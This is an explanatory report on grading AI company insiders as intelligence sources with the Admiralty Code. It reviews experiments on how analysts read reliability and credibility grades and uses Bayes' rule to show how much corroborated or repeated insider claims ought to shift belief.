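# Grading AI company insiders as intelligence sources: reliability, credibility and conflict with official statements

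## What is source grading, and which insiders would it be applied to?

Source grading is the practice in which an intelligence officer who passes on information attaches a short code to it, so that the next reader knows how far to rely on it. The best-known code is the Admiralty Code, or NATO system, which has two parts. A letter from A to F stands for source reliability, which is how far the person or organisation behind the information can be trusted in general. A number from 1 to 6 stands for information credibility, which is how likely a particular claim is to be true. A report marked B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true.

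AI company employees pose the kind of problem the code was meant for, although it wasn't designed with AI companies in mind. For example, an engineer might say that a company cut a safety test short, while the company says it followed its procedures. Few outsiders can check. A legislator or reporter still has to decide how much to believe, and without a systematic method will probably believe whichever side already seemed more trustworthy.

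### Origin and spread

The Admiralty code is named after the British Admiralty, the ministry that ran the Royal Navy. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) traces the code to the Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division during the Second World War. Ewen Montagu, who served in the division, credited its director, John Godfrey, with devising it. If Montagu was right, the code dates from between 1939 and 1942, when Godfrey was director according to the archive catalogue AIM25. An exact year is harder to support. *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, from the intelligence methods newsletter pangearesearch, gives 1939 and cites Donald McLachlan's 1968 history of the division, *Room 39*. According to the newsletter, Godfrey needed a quick way to weigh the many reports from ships, agents and allied services,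 because writing a long caveat for each one was impractical.

After the war, NATO wrote the code into a standard, STANAG 2511, and later into its joint doctrine publication AJP-2.1. Hanson (2015), in *The Admiralty Code*, describes it as a tool of police investigators as well as intelligence analysts, and recommends it to students for telling information from misinformation. Of the 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts whom Kelly and colleagues recruited, only 62% said they were familiar with the code's two scales.

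### The two scales

The US Army printed its version in an appendix to *FM 2-22.3* (2006), the manual for soldiers who gather intelligence from people. NATO's AJP-2.1 has the same twelve grades but labels a few of them differently.

| Grade | US Army label | NATO label, where different | US Army definition, condensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | Completely reliable | No doubt of authenticity, trustworthiness or competency; history of complete reliability |
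| B | Usually reliable | – | Minor doubt on one or more of these points; past information mostly valid |
| C | Fairly reliable | – | Doubt on one or more of these points, though earlier reports have included valid information |
| D | Not usually reliable | – | Significant doubt on one or more of these points, though earlier reports have included valid information |
| E | Unreliable | – | Lacking in authenticity, trustworthiness and competency; a history of invalid information |
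| F | Cannot be judged | Reliability cannot be judged | No basis exists for evaluating the reliability of the source |
| 1 | Confirmed | Confirmed by other sources | Confirmed by other independent sources; logical in itself; consistent with other information |
| 2 | Probably true | – | Not confirmed; logical in itself; consistent with other information |
| 3 | Possibly true | – | Not confirmed; reasonably logical in itself; agrees with some other information |
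| 4 | Doubtfully true | Doubtful | Not confirmed; possible but not logical; no other information to compare |
| 5 | Improbable | – | Not confirmed; not logical in itself; contradicted by other information |
| 6 | Cannot be judged | Truth cannot be judged | No basis exists for evaluating the validity of the information |

Under the Army manual, every letter depends on what the source has reported before, and a source with no earlier reports must get an F. The definitions of A to E also mention authenticity, trustworthiness and competency, which the appendix leaves undefined. In ordinary use, authenticity means that the source is who he or she claims to be, trustworthiness that the source is honest, and competency that the source understood what he or she saw. The 2003 version of the NATO standard, which Kelly and colleagues quote, based the letters more plainly on record alone, with an A for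 a "tried and trusted" source and an E for one that had "proved unworthy of any confidence".

Number grades 2 to 5 all apply to claims that are "not confirmed", so a claim with a single origin cannot rise above 2, however sensible it is and however good its source. To reach 1, it needs corroboration from someone who did not get the information from the original source. Two newspapers that interviewed the same engineer do not corroborate each other, because they are repeating one claim through different channels, which is known as circular reporting.

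Some ordinary claims fit none of the Army's definitions. If a claim makes good sense but everything else on the subject contradicts it, grade 5 doesn't fit, because it covers only claims that are both illogical and contradicted. Grade 3 doesn't fit either, because it requires agreement with at least some other information. The 2003 NATO wording handles this case better, since it assigned a 5 to information that "positively contradicts" earlier reporting or departs markedly from the known pattern of the target's behaviour. The Army's definitions have a similar gap for a sensible claim on a subject about which the grader knows nothing else. Grade 4 covers only the illogical version, so the grader is left with 6. An AI company insider's claim could realistically fall into these gaps, since it may be plausible, new to everyone outside the company and flatly contradicted by the employer.

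The Army manual's table labels grade 5 "Improbable", but the accompanying paragraph defines it more strictly, as information that "is considered to be false". Two readers of the manual could therefore interpret a 5 on a disputed claim quite differently.

### Why the letter and the number stay apart

Reliable sources are sometimes mistaken or deceived, and unreliable ones sometimes tell the truth. If a grader bases the number for a claim's credibility on the letter for its source's reliability, the reader can no longer tell whether anyone checked the claim.

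Suppose a wartime intelligence office has a source in an enemy harbour, a pilot who has been right for three years. The pilot now reports that a battleship entered dry dock this morning, but the dock is too short for the ship, and photographs from the same hour show the dock empty. The office grades this report A5. The pilot keeps the A for reliability because one bad report does not undo three good years, and the claim gets a 5 for credibility because the other evidence contradicts it.

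Another informant has sold the office invented stories before, and now reports that a tanker sailed at dawn. A patrol aircraft photographs the tanker at sea, and a listening station separately picks up its signals. The office grades the report E1. It can act on the claim but still has no reason to believe the informant's next one.

A dock foreman who is usually right reports that a supply ship will load fuel on Friday. His report fits the fuel deliveries the office already knows about, but no one else has mentioned the Friday loading, so the office grades the report B2. A stranger phones to describe a type of vessel that nobody in the office has heard of. The office has no earlier calls to judge the stranger by and nothing to compare the description with, so it grades the report F6.

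The separation has critics. A reliable source's claims are more often true than an unreliable source's, so the two judgments are related even though the form records them separately. Kelly and colleagues question whether graders can treat them as fully independent, and leave open whether they should. Experiments suggest that analysts often don't keep the two separate. A modest defence of the rule is that it governs only how graders record their judgments, not what anyone finally believes. The Army's definitions for the numbers cover confirmation, logic and fit with other information, and none mentions the source's character. Readers can combine two separate grades later, but they couldn't recover the two from a single blended grade.

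### What F and 6 mean

F and 6 come last on their scales but are not part of the ranking from best to worst. *FM 2-22.3* explains that an F means only that the source has no reporting history to judge by, not necessarily that the source is untrustworthy. It also notes that graders generally use a 6 for completely new information, which is not necessarily false.

This misreading occurs in practice. *Source Rating*, an online guide for cybersecurity analysts, redefines the letters so that D covers sources of unknown reliability and F means "unreliable or deceptive", and it instructs analysts to exclude F material from decisions entirely. Someone who learned the letters from that guide and then saw an F on a first-time whistleblower's report would discard a claim that the grader had merely declined to judge.

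Even when the reader understands it, an F carries little information. pangearesearch gives the example of an analyst following social media during a crisis, who must assign the same F to a long-established account with a verified owner and to an anonymous account opened that morning. Likewise, a former head of an AI company's safety team and an anonymous forum poster would both start at F if neither had reported anything before, although hardly anyone would treat them alike. The code also has no place for the source's motive or the age of the information, which both matter a good deal when the source has just left a company on bad terms. A grader who wants to record these has to write them out beside the code.

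### Who assigns the grade and who reads it

Often one person grades a report and another uses it. Kelly and colleagues call these two steps encoding and decoding. A grader who considers the source completely reliable and the claim possibly true writes A3. An analyst elsewhere, who may never have met the source, then uses that grade to decide how heavily to weigh the claim.

The reporting chapter of the Army manual, *FM 2-22.3 Human Intelligence Collector Operations*, describes the reviews a report can go through. The collector who spoke to the source writes the report, and must include everything the source provided and label any comments the collector adds. The team leader reviews it and puts a copy in the source's file. A management team above the collectors reviews it again and can send questions back, and a higher staff section makes the final checks before releasing it. Urgent information,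 such as warning of a coming attack, can go straight to the units in danger, but only with a clear warning that it is "unevaluated information".

Very little of this process exists for AI insiders who talk to the public. A journalist may do something like the collector's job by finding out who the insider is and what they saw, and an editor may review the result. But readers get no grade, and often no name. Social media posts reach readers with neither a review nor the Army's warning label.

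### The insiders in question

In this report, an insider is a current or former employee, contractor or board member of an AI company who speaks about it from inside knowledge.

The most visible insider is the named resigner, who leaves and explains why in an open letter or an interview. Outsiders can check the resigner's identity and former job, and can hold them to their claims later. But the resigner's access (what they could see or hear first-hand) ended on their last day of work, so their claims about the company's present conduct may rest on what former colleagues tell them.

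A current employee has fresher access than a former one and more to lose. Some insiders speak under their own names, and their silence on a point may reflect a confidentiality agreement more than ignorance. Others talk to reporters anonymously. The reporter may know who an anonymous source is, but the reader does not and has to grade the source through the news outlet. The reader also cannot tell whether the "people familiar with the matter" in two different articles are the same people.

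A litigant is an insider who makes claims in a lawsuit, as a party or a witness. Litigants may stand to gain or lose money or reputation, but they can be punished for lying under oath, and the other side can challenge their testimony. A former board member may know a lot about what executives told the board but little about what happened in the laboratory.

These people end up in the same sort of dispute. The insider describes something that happened, or warns of something that will, and the company answers with an official statement, meaning anything it issues in its own name, from a spokesperson's denial to a risk report or a securities filing. Suppose an engineer tells an interviewer that managers cut a safety test from six weeks to two, that they did it to meet a launch date, and that the resulting model is dangerous. A grader would treat this as one source making three reports. The engineer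 gets a single letter, but the claims about the test's length, the managers' motive and the model's danger each need their own number, because a calendar could settle the first while perhaps no available evidence could settle the last. The company's reply is also a report from a source with its own record and interests, and it is graded by the same rules.

No intelligence service, regulator or other official body appears to have published grades of this kind for AI company insiders, though an intelligence service may keep them in secret, since agencies do not normally publish their source files. Anyone applying the Admiralty Code to these insiders therefore has to reason from military doctrine, research on how people judge sources, and cases in which the facts later came out. The resulting grade is an argument about the evidence and has no official standing.

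## Do trained analysts use the scale consistently?

Trained analysts mostly agree on which grades are better than others, but they disagree about how much better. They also often fail to follow the doctrine's requirement to judge the source and the claim separately. The evidence comes from a handful of experiments. The US Army ran most of them in the 1960s and 1970s, and researchers working for Canada's defence department led a newer group. All of the experiments concern military intelligence, so they apply to AI company insiders only by analogy.

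### How graders assign the codes

In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace studied how intelligence staff in two American corps graded reports during field exercises. The staff left more than half of the reports ungraded. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) gives the counts for the rest. Of 695 reports with both a letter and a number, 608 (87%) had matching ranks: A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6. B2 alone accounted for 518 reports, which is 75% of the 695, or 72% of the researchers' 716 raw ratings.

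Some clustering on the diagonal is reasonable, because good sources tend to pass on good information. But this doesn't explain the imbalance in the remaining 87 reports. Graders rated the source higher than the claim in 75 of them, and lower in only 12. More than half of the 36 possible codes never appeared. Icard's list of unused codes includes A5, E1 and every combination of F with a number from 1 to 5. When graders did not know the source, they did not judge the claim either, although the doctrine does not prevent them from checking an unknown source's claim against other evidence.

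Baker and Mace then tested officers on an intelligence course, using reports for which the instructors had already decided the correct grades. Samet (1975) summarises the results in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*. The officers' letters differed from the instructors' about 15% of the time, and their numbers about 49% of the time. The higher rate for numbers is surprising, since the number is supposed to rest on things a grader can check, such as whether another source confirms the claim. Baker and Mace also gave officers a flow chart of simple questions to guide their grading, but it didn't make the grades more accurate. The officers were still students, so experienced graders might have done better.

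### How readers interpret them

Samet's own experiment studied how recipients interpret a code. His subjects were 37 Army captains near the end of a career course for intelligence officers. Twenty-one had used the scales before the course, typically for about a year. The captains completed written tasks and repeated most of them two weeks later. Samet excluded another 12 officers because their answers were incoherent, so his results probably make the scale look somewhat better than it is.

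In one task, the captains read that the enemy would attack either camp X or camp Y. One report named camp X and the other camp Y, and the captains saw only the two reports' codes, for example A3 and C1. In every pair, one report had the better letter and the other had the better number. Across 100 pairs, the captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Only one captain relied mainly on the letter in both sessions.

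In another task, the captains estimated the probability that a report with each code was true. Their average estimates were 96% for an A1, 81% for a B2, 60% for a C3 and 14% for an E5. One step down the number scale lowered the estimate about as much as two steps down the letter scale. An E1, a confirmed claim from an unreliable source, got about 75%, while an A5, an improbable claim from a completely reliable source, got about 38%.

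Individual captains differed widely from these averages. When they judged single grades, their estimates ranged from 40% to 80% for "fairly reliable", and likewise for "possibly true" (a 3). One captain could therefore consider a report graded 3 slightly more likely false than true, while another considered it probably true. They agreed much more on the order of the codes. When Samet ranked the 25 codes by each captain's estimates, the average correlation between pairs of captains was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Meeland and Rhyne had found similar agreement in 1967, when they asked collectors, analysts and users of intelligence how much relative confidence each code deserved.

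Individual captains were not always consistent with themselves either. A captain might choose the camp named in an A3 report over the camp named in a C1 report, but later give the C1 a higher probability of being true. Kelly and colleagues report that about a third of Samet's comparisons between the two tasks were either inconsistent in this way or ambiguous because the captain had given both codes the same probability. Nearly all the captains had some such answers.

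Samet also tested whether the captains treated the letter and the number as independent. He told them that a computer fault had deleted one half of a code and asked how likely each possible missing grade was. Ten of the 37 captains answered as if the remaining half did not help predict the missing one, as would be true if the two were independent. The other 27 thought the matching grade most likely, such as a 2 with a B or a 3 with a C. Their expectation was realistic, because Baker and his colleagues had seen the same pattern in the field. Afterwards, 24 of the 37 said that they could not truly make the two judgments independently.

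The captains' reliance on the source's record is understandable, since it is the best available guide to a claim when a grader knows nothing else about it. Samet argued that the reliability and credibility ratings are not independent in logic or in practice. But the captains' answers don't show that graders are unable to keep the source's record out of the credibility number, because Samet asked them to guess missing grades and interpret complete ones, and never gave them a report to grade.

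### What analysts look for when they are free to choose

Three years after Samet's study, Miron, Patten and Halpin tried to find out which qualities of a report intelligence staff distinguish. According to the Army Research Institute's *Abstracts of ARI Research Publications, FY 1978* (1980), they asked 21 trained and 34 untrained Army intelligence personnel to rate 40 reports on 50 scales, including the two official ones. They then looked for groups of scales whose ratings rose and fell together, which would suggest that the raters were making the same judgment on each scale in the group.

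The raters treated reliability and accuracy (the Army's name at the time for information credibility) as one judgment, separate from relevance and from what the researchers tentatively called directness. According to Icard, accuracy explained 57% of the differences in rated quality, relevance 19% and directness 6%. The researchers suggested replacing both official scales with scales for these three qualities, once further work had shown that the qualities were stable.

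Halpin, Moses and Johnson did some of that work in the same year. One group of 28 captains rated 40 messages from the Battle of the Bulge, and another 28 rated 40 messages from an invented conflict. Two broad concepts dominated both sets of ratings: whether the message was true, and whether it was relevant, important or threatening. The Admiralty Code doesn't grade the second concept. It may still affect grades, because a grader may be tempted to give a better number to a claim that would matter a great deal if true, such as an insider's warning about a dangerous model.

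### When the letter and the number disagree

In codes such as A5 and E1, the rating of the source's reliability conflicts with the rating of the information's credibility. Slovic found in 1966 that people given two cues used both when the cues agreed but relied on only one when they disagreed. If analysts do the same, and don't always pick the same cue, they should interpret A5 and E1 less consistently than A1 and E5. Kelly and colleagues call this prediction the attribute consistency hypothesis.

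In 2023, Mandel and colleagues tested whether analysts interpret a code less consistently when its reliability and credibility ratings conflict. In two small experiments with a combined 57 analysts, the analysts estimated how likely a report with a given code was to be accurate, and later answered the same question again. Their two answers were closer together when the ratings matched than when they conflicted, which seemed to confirm the hypothesis.

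Kelly and colleagues, including Mandel, suspected that the scoring method had produced this result. Analysts give very high estimates for A1 and very low ones for E5, and the 2023 scoring rule tended to record smaller errors for answers near either end of the scale. Matching codes like these would therefore have looked more stable even if analysts were equally erratic about all codes. They designed a new rule that mildly penalises extreme answers instead, and ran two larger experiments.

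The first experiment had 74 analysts, 52 Canadian and 22 British, who took part online. They saw the two scales and then six codes, with no report attached. For each code, they used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with that code would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered every question twice except the one on trustworthiness. The second experiment put the same questions to 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States, 13% of whom said they had seen the scales before.

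The letter and the number had large and almost equal effects on the ratings. Among the analysts, the effect size (generalised eta squared, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that a factor explains) was 0.51 for the letter and 0.48 for the number. Among the public, the figures were 0.27 and 0.26, so people without training also gave the two similar weight, although the code explained less of the variation in their ratings. In both groups, a good number raised the ratings more when the source was reliable.

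This near-equality conflicts with Samet's finding that the number dominates. One possible reason is that Samet described a situation, an attack on a camp, while Kelly and colleagues showed only the codes. Another is that Samet asked whether an event would happen, which is a question about the claim, while Kelly and colleagues asked about several kinds of quality. Their comparison of A5 with E1 suggests that the question matters. Analysts rated E1 information as slightly more accurate than A5 information (by 0.27 standard deviations), but they rated A5 information as more trustworthy, even though the question was about the information, not the source. They showed no clear preference when asked which they would use. The public also rated A5 information as more trustworthy, but their accuracy ratings did not reliably differ.

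The results did not support the hypothesis about conflicting codes. With the new scoring rule, the analysts' answers were most stable for codes with a moderate mismatch, such as A3 or C1, and least stable for matching codes such as A1 and E5. The public's answers were also most stable for moderate mismatches, but their stability for matching codes did not differ clearly from that for the other codes. When Kelly and colleagues rescored the 2023 data, the original finding disappeared there too.

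That doesn't prove that people read matching codes less reliably. The old rule favoured extreme answers and the new one counts against them, so each may have shaped its own result. A fairer test is to compare codes that people place near the middle of the scale, where neither rule has much effect. In the 2023 data, analysts were slightly more consistent on C3 than on A5 or E1, but only the difference from E1 was statistically significant. Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right.

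Analysts who were inconsistent with one kind of code also tended to be inconsistent with the others. This pattern was weaker among the public, and scores on a short test of reflective thinking did not predict who would be consistent. So it may matter who reads a grade, but nobody has yet found a good way to pick consistent readers.

None of this research shows whether the graders or readers were right. Samet's camps were imaginary, and the codes that Kelly and colleagues used weren't attached to real reports. Analysts could all agree on what a B2 means and still be wrong about how often B2 reports are true.

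### Should the scale be replaced?

In the fullest critique of the scale, *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* (2019), Irwin and Mandel complain, among other things, that the boundaries between grades are vague. The doctrine doesn't say how many correct reports turn a "fairly reliable" source into a "usually reliable" one. Samet's results support this complaint. The captains in his study had just reread the official definitions, but their estimates for the grade "not usually reliable" still differed by up to 55 percentage points.

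They also object that each grade mixes several criteria. A C could describe an honest source who doesn't understand the subject or an expert who sometimes lies. A reader would want to check the first source's interpretation and the second's motives, but can't tell from the grade which kind of source it describes.

The letter also applies to the source as a whole, regardless of access or topic. An employee who buys computer chips for an AI company might be an excellent source on its spending and a poor one on its safety tests. Samet had already suggested rating a source's reliability separately for each subject. Separate ratings would matter even more for insiders than for most military sources, because large companies divide their work and often restrict who can see what.

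Irwin and Mandel's last complaint is that B2 is a safe choice. It rates the source as good but not perfect and the claim as likely but unconfirmed, so it is unlikely to embarrass the grader later. The 518 B2s in the 1968 exercises fit the idea that graders play safe, but they don't establish it. The exercises may have contained many decent reports from decent sources, and no one seems to have asked the graders why they chose B2.

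As remedies, Irwin and Mandel propose that analysts state a numerical probability that the information is accurate, talk to the collectors who obtained it, and revise the evaluation when new information arrives. They also list questions for analysts to ask themselves while grading. In 2024, Mandel and Irwin added that several people could judge the same report separately and then combine their answers. Kelly and colleagues mention this as a way to make evaluations more accurate and consistent.

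Samet had proposed something similar in 1975. Each report would carry one figure for how likely it was to be true, and that figure would already take the source's record into account. The intelligence service would still keep a record of each source's reliability, but mainly to manage its sources and to fall back on when it knew nothing else about a claim. Of his 37 captains, 21 favoured a single scale.

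There is still a reasonable case for keeping the code. Icard, who wants to reform it, grants that reliability and credibility are both relevant and that five levels plus a "cannot be judged" option allow fairly fine distinctions. Samet's captains agreed closely on the order of the codes, which is enough for someone who only needs to decide which of several reports to check first. If a single figure such as 60% replaced the code, readers couldn't tell whether the report was a plausible story from a doubtful source or a strange one from an excellent source.

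Icard also argues that numbers would not cure the inconsistency, since officers differ widely over which probability a word such as "possible" stands for. This is a weak argument against numbers, because a grader who writes down a number spares the reader from having to translate a word into one. Samet's objection is better. He argued that graders may be unable to give accurate probabilities. About 70% of the claims they mark as 70% likely should turn out to be true, and he expected it to be hard to train people to achieve this.

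Most of the remedies can be used alongside the existing code. A grader can write B2 and add a sentence on what the source was in a position to see, and a second grader can do the same without looking at the first grader's answer.

### A formal rule for combining the two halves

Icard's proposal keeps all twelve grades but changes how they interact. The number comes first, and the letter then adjusts it. He states this in a formal logic of belief revision, which describes how a rational agent should change its beliefs when new information arrives.

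The officer starts by imagining the possible situations and ranking them from most to least plausible in light of the evidence. In Icard's example, a source says his country is building eight nuclear submarines. The officer has two other pieces of evidence, one that the country has received eight submarine hulls and the other that it has decided to buy new nuclear reactors. If both are true, the claim gets a 1. If only the delivery of the hulls is true, it gets a 2. If neither is true, the officer has nothing to judge the claim by, and it gets a 6.

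The source's letter then adjusts the claim's rank. An A improves it by three ranks, a B by two and a C by one. A D worsens it by one rank and an E by two, while an F leaves it unchanged. The result always stays between 1 and 5. For a claim that started at 6, the result depends only on the source's reliability.

The rule is clear and easy to apply, but some of its results are odd. The table compares the rule's results for several codes with the average probabilities Samet's captains assigned to them.

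| Code | Captains' average probability that the report is true | Number after Icard's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 96% | 1 |
| B2 | 81% | 1 |
| E1 | about 75% | 3 |
| C3 | 60% | 2 |
| A5 | about 38% | 2 |
| E5 | 14% | 5 |

Icard designed the logic to reflect the finding that officers care more about credibility than about reliability. Yet his rule ranks A5 above E1, while Samet's captains thought an E1 report was about twice as likely to be true as an A5 report. An A rating raises a claim by three ranks, which is enough to outweigh almost any other evidence. The rule also turns a B2 into a 1, the rank that Icard matches with "confirmed", although nobody has confirmed the claim. Icard chose the sizes of these adjustments himself and did not estimate them from data. Smaller adjustments would reduce both problems.

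Icard also connects the scale to a simpler classification with three levels for the source (honest, imprecise or dishonest) and three for the content (true, indeterminate or false). It separates an honest person who passes on something false, which he calls misinformation, from a dishonest person who says something false, which he calls an objective lie. These distinctions are useful for judging a disputed insider, but a grader can usually make them only after the facts have come out.

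The three levels have some basis in how analysts read the code. By Icard's account, Mandel and colleagues found that analysts treat A, B and C as broadly positive and D and E as broadly negative, with a similar divide between 3 and 4. The probabilities analysts gave for F and 6 fell between the two groups. So although the doctrine places F and 6 outside the ranking, analysts appear to read them as middle grades.

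### What this means for an insider's grade

Suppose a safety engineer resigns from an AI company and says publicly that managers cut a test from six weeks to two. A journalist obtains the company's test calendar from someone else, and it shows a two-week test. The engineer has no record as a source, so the letter is F, and the calendar independently confirms the claim, so the number is 1. But F1 is one of the codes that graders in the 1968 exercises never used. A grader with the same habits would probably either write F6, ignoring the confirmation, or raise the engineer's letter to B.

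A simple precaution is to have one person grade the claim without knowing who made it, and another grade the source without seeing the claim. This won't always work, because an account of a particular safety test may reveal the source. If there is only one grader, it probably helps to grade the claim first and write down the evidence for that grade before considering the source's reputation.

Readers of the grade also need that written evidence. If the engineer's claim had been graded F3 instead, one reader might have judged it 40% likely to be true and another 80%. Some would also have read the F as a mild mark against the engineer. A line such as "first public claim; worked on the test team until March; no documents seen" would prevent much of this confusion and record the engineer's access, which the code leaves out.

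The wording of the question matters too. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that people asked whether an insider's claim is *trustworthy* will lean towards their opinion of the insider, even when they have separate information about the claim. An editor or legislative aide who wants to know whether managers shortened the test should ask how likely that is.

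## How much should a graded report change what one believes?

How much a report should change a reader's mind depends on how likely the claim seemed beforehand, and on how much more likely the source was to make the report if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines the two. Samet's captains saw only the codes, so they had neither piece of information.

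### One source

Suppose an engineer says publicly that managers at her AI company cut a safety test short. Before hearing this, a reader thought there was a 10% chance that they had. The reader then estimates that there was an 80% chance she would make the claim if it were true, and a 10% chance she would make it if it were false, because she might have misread the schedule or wanted to hurt the company.

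Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, gives the short version of the rule that he and other CIA analysts tested:

R = P × L

P, the prior odds, is the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, before the report arrives. Here it is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 1/9. L, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 8. R, the revised odds, is 1/9 × 8, or 8/9. Dividing R by 1 + R gives a probability of 8/17, or about 47%.

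Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 1,000 companies like this one, managers at 100 cut the test, and 80 of those companies have an engineer who says so. Managers at the other 900 did not cut it, but 90 of those companies have an engineer who says they did. That makes 170 accusations, of which 80 are true. The claim is still slightly more likely to be false than true, even though the source is fairly good, because a false accusation could arise at 900 companies and a true one at only 100.

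A likelihood ratio above 1 raises belief, one below 1 lowers it, and one of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. Some striking evidence has a ratio close to 1. In the mid-1970s, a CIA office used Bayes' rule to estimate the chance of war in the Middle East. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* gives a simplified example in which an analyst puts the probability that Israel is planning a major offensive against Syria at 10%. Israel's finance minister then says on the radio that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks the minister would be 99% likely to say this if Israel were planning an attack and 80% likely to say it if not, so the probability rises only to 12%. A company's routine denial may also have a ratio near 1, because the company would be almost as likely to issue it if the insider's report were true as if it were false.

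The weight of a report depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, not on their size. If fear of a lawsuit halved the engineer's chance of speaking in both cases, to 40% and 5%, the ratio would still be 8. A frightened insider who does speak therefore deserves as much weight as a bold one, other things being equal. Fear matters more when interpreting silence. The reader's 10% should fall to about 2% if the bold engineer says nothing, but only to about 7% if the frightened one says nothing.

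The ratio also depends on what would be happening if the claim were false. Zlotnick describes an analyst who sees a large country move troops towards a small neighbour's border. The troops are weaker evidence of an invasion than they first appear, because the large country would also move them if it only wanted to frighten its neighbour. Similarly, the engineer may claim that managers shortened the test to meet a launch date when they had in fact automated part of it. She would have seen the same shorter test either way. If she would be almost as likely to make the accusation if it were false, her report is weak evidence of the managers' motive.

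### A second source

Now a second engineer, just as good a source as the first, makes the same claim. If the two are independent, the reader multiplies by 8 again. The odds become 64/9, and the probability rises to about 88%.

The two sources must be conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, the first report does not change the chance of the second. The second engineer must be 80% likely to make the claim if it is true and 10% likely if it is false, whether or not the first has spoken. The engineers' reports can still be related, since two good sources will often agree because they saw the same thing.

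At the other extreme, the second engineer has only read the first one's post and would certainly repeat it whether the claim was true or false. The second report's likelihood ratio is therefore 1 ÷ 1, so the probability stays at 47%, and ten more people repeating the post would not change it. A later report can be defined as circular if, given the earlier one, it was equally likely to appear whether the claim was true or false.

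Usually the reader doesn't know which of these cases applies. Say there is an even chance that the second engineer is repeating the first. If the claim is true, the probability that she reports it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If the claim is false, the probability that she reports it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Her report then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which raises the probability that the claim is true to 59%.

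The answer is below 67%, the midpoint between 47% and 88%, because a repeater always agrees, while an independent source sometimes would not. The agreement therefore raises the chance that the second engineer is a repeater from 50% to about 70%.

| Chance beforehand that the second source only repeats the first | Probability that the claim is true after both reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 10% | 79% |
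| 25% | 70% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 75% | 52% |
| 100% | 47% |

Even a 10% chance of copying reduces what the second source adds by more than a fifth.

A second source who has been in contact with the first can still add evidence, however. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes the general principle that people who depend on one another add nothing by agreeing, and thinks that rejecting it matters for how we judge rumours. The arithmetic supports a limited version of this view. Suppose the second engineer hears the claim from the first but passes it on only if it fits what she knows about the schedule. If she would pass it on 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, her report has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability from 47% to 73%.

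Sources who have never met can also fail to be independent. *From Unreliable Sources*, the philosopher Tucker's critique of how intelligence services reason from human sources, gives the example of Iraqi opposition figures who told Western agencies that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. They had an interest in saying so, and would probably have told similar stories even with no shared information. If both engineers lost their jobs in the same round of layoffs, a false accusation from one makes a false accusation from the other more likely. If the chance of a false accusation from the second engineer rises from 10% to 40%, that engineer's ratio falls from 8 to 2, and the probability reaches only 64%.

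Tucker defines independence as the absence of information passing between sources. This definition works well when one person's decision to talk prompts others to talk. Investigators sometimes persuade one member of a sworn group to talk, then tell the others that someone has talked, without revealing what was said. The first statement causes the later ones but doesn't supply their content. Similarly, employees who come forward because of a colleague's resignation letter can still give independent accounts if they describe what they saw themselves. But the definition doesn't cover shared motives, which the reader has to consider separately.

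### The parts of a source's reliability

The 80% and the 10% used so far are assumptions. David Schum, a psychologist and mathematician who studied evidence throughout his career, analysed what such figures depend on. His *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence* (2005) distinguishes the relevance of evidence, its credibility and how strongly it favours a conclusion. Secular Frontier's *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* (2016), which applies Schum's ideas to history, explains that a person's report of an event is different from the event itself. Schum's *Knowledge, probability, and credibility* (1989) treats inferring the event from the report as a "cascaded inference", a chain in which every link is uncertain.

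The chain starts with the engineer's access to the test. She may have been on the test team, or worked in another building and heard about the test at lunch. If she had access, she also needed to observe accurately, which Schum calls observational sensitivity. She may have seen the whole calendar or only glanced at one page during a meeting.

Next, her belief should follow from what she observed. Schum calls this objectivity, and expectations, wishes and faulty memory can all damage it. Finally, veracity requires that she say what she believes. *Tests of testimonial credibility (Schum)* (1998), a lecture slide, lists things to check along the chain, including the conditions and duration of the observation, the witness's expertise, stakes and motives, outside influence, and conflicts with earlier statements by the witness.

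A sincere source can still have a low likelihood ratio. Imagine that the engineer had decided months ago that her managers didn't care about safety. If they cut the test, there is an 80% chance that she would come to believe it and say so. If they didn't, there is a 60% chance that she would misread an ordinary schedule change as a cut, and say so just as honestly. Her ratio is 1.3, so her report should raise the reader's probability that the test was cut from 10% to about 13%. Evidence of her honesty would not raise the ratio, because her lack of objectivity is what makes it low.

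Dishonesty weakens a source's reports in a similar way, by adding false ones. A more careful engineer might believe in the cut 90% of the time if it happened and 5% of the time if it didn't. If she says only what she believes, her ratio is 18 and the probability rises to 67%. If she would also make the claim 30% of the time when she doesn't believe it, her ratio drops to about 2.8 and the probability rises only to 24%.

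A report that has passed through another person has an extra link where errors can enter. Suppose the original engineer told a former colleague, who resigned before the test and now speaks in public. If the colleague relays the engineer's account correctly 90% of the time and reverses it the other 10%, that alone reduces the ratio from 8 to about 4 and the final probability from 47% to 31%.

Tucker doubts that every source needs to understand the information. A spy can send true information through a colleague who misunderstands it. Similarly, an employee might hand over a test calendar that she can't interpret. Her opinion of the test may be worth little, but the calendar could still be good evidence if it is authentic.

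### Tucker's critique of the Admiralty Code

Tucker's main criticism of the Admiralty Code is that it leaves the calculation unfinished. He takes the letter to correspond to the likelihood and the number to the prior probability of the claim. The grader records both, but nobody multiplies them or compares the product with the one for a rival explanation. A reader who receives a B3 therefore has some of the inputs but no method for combining them.

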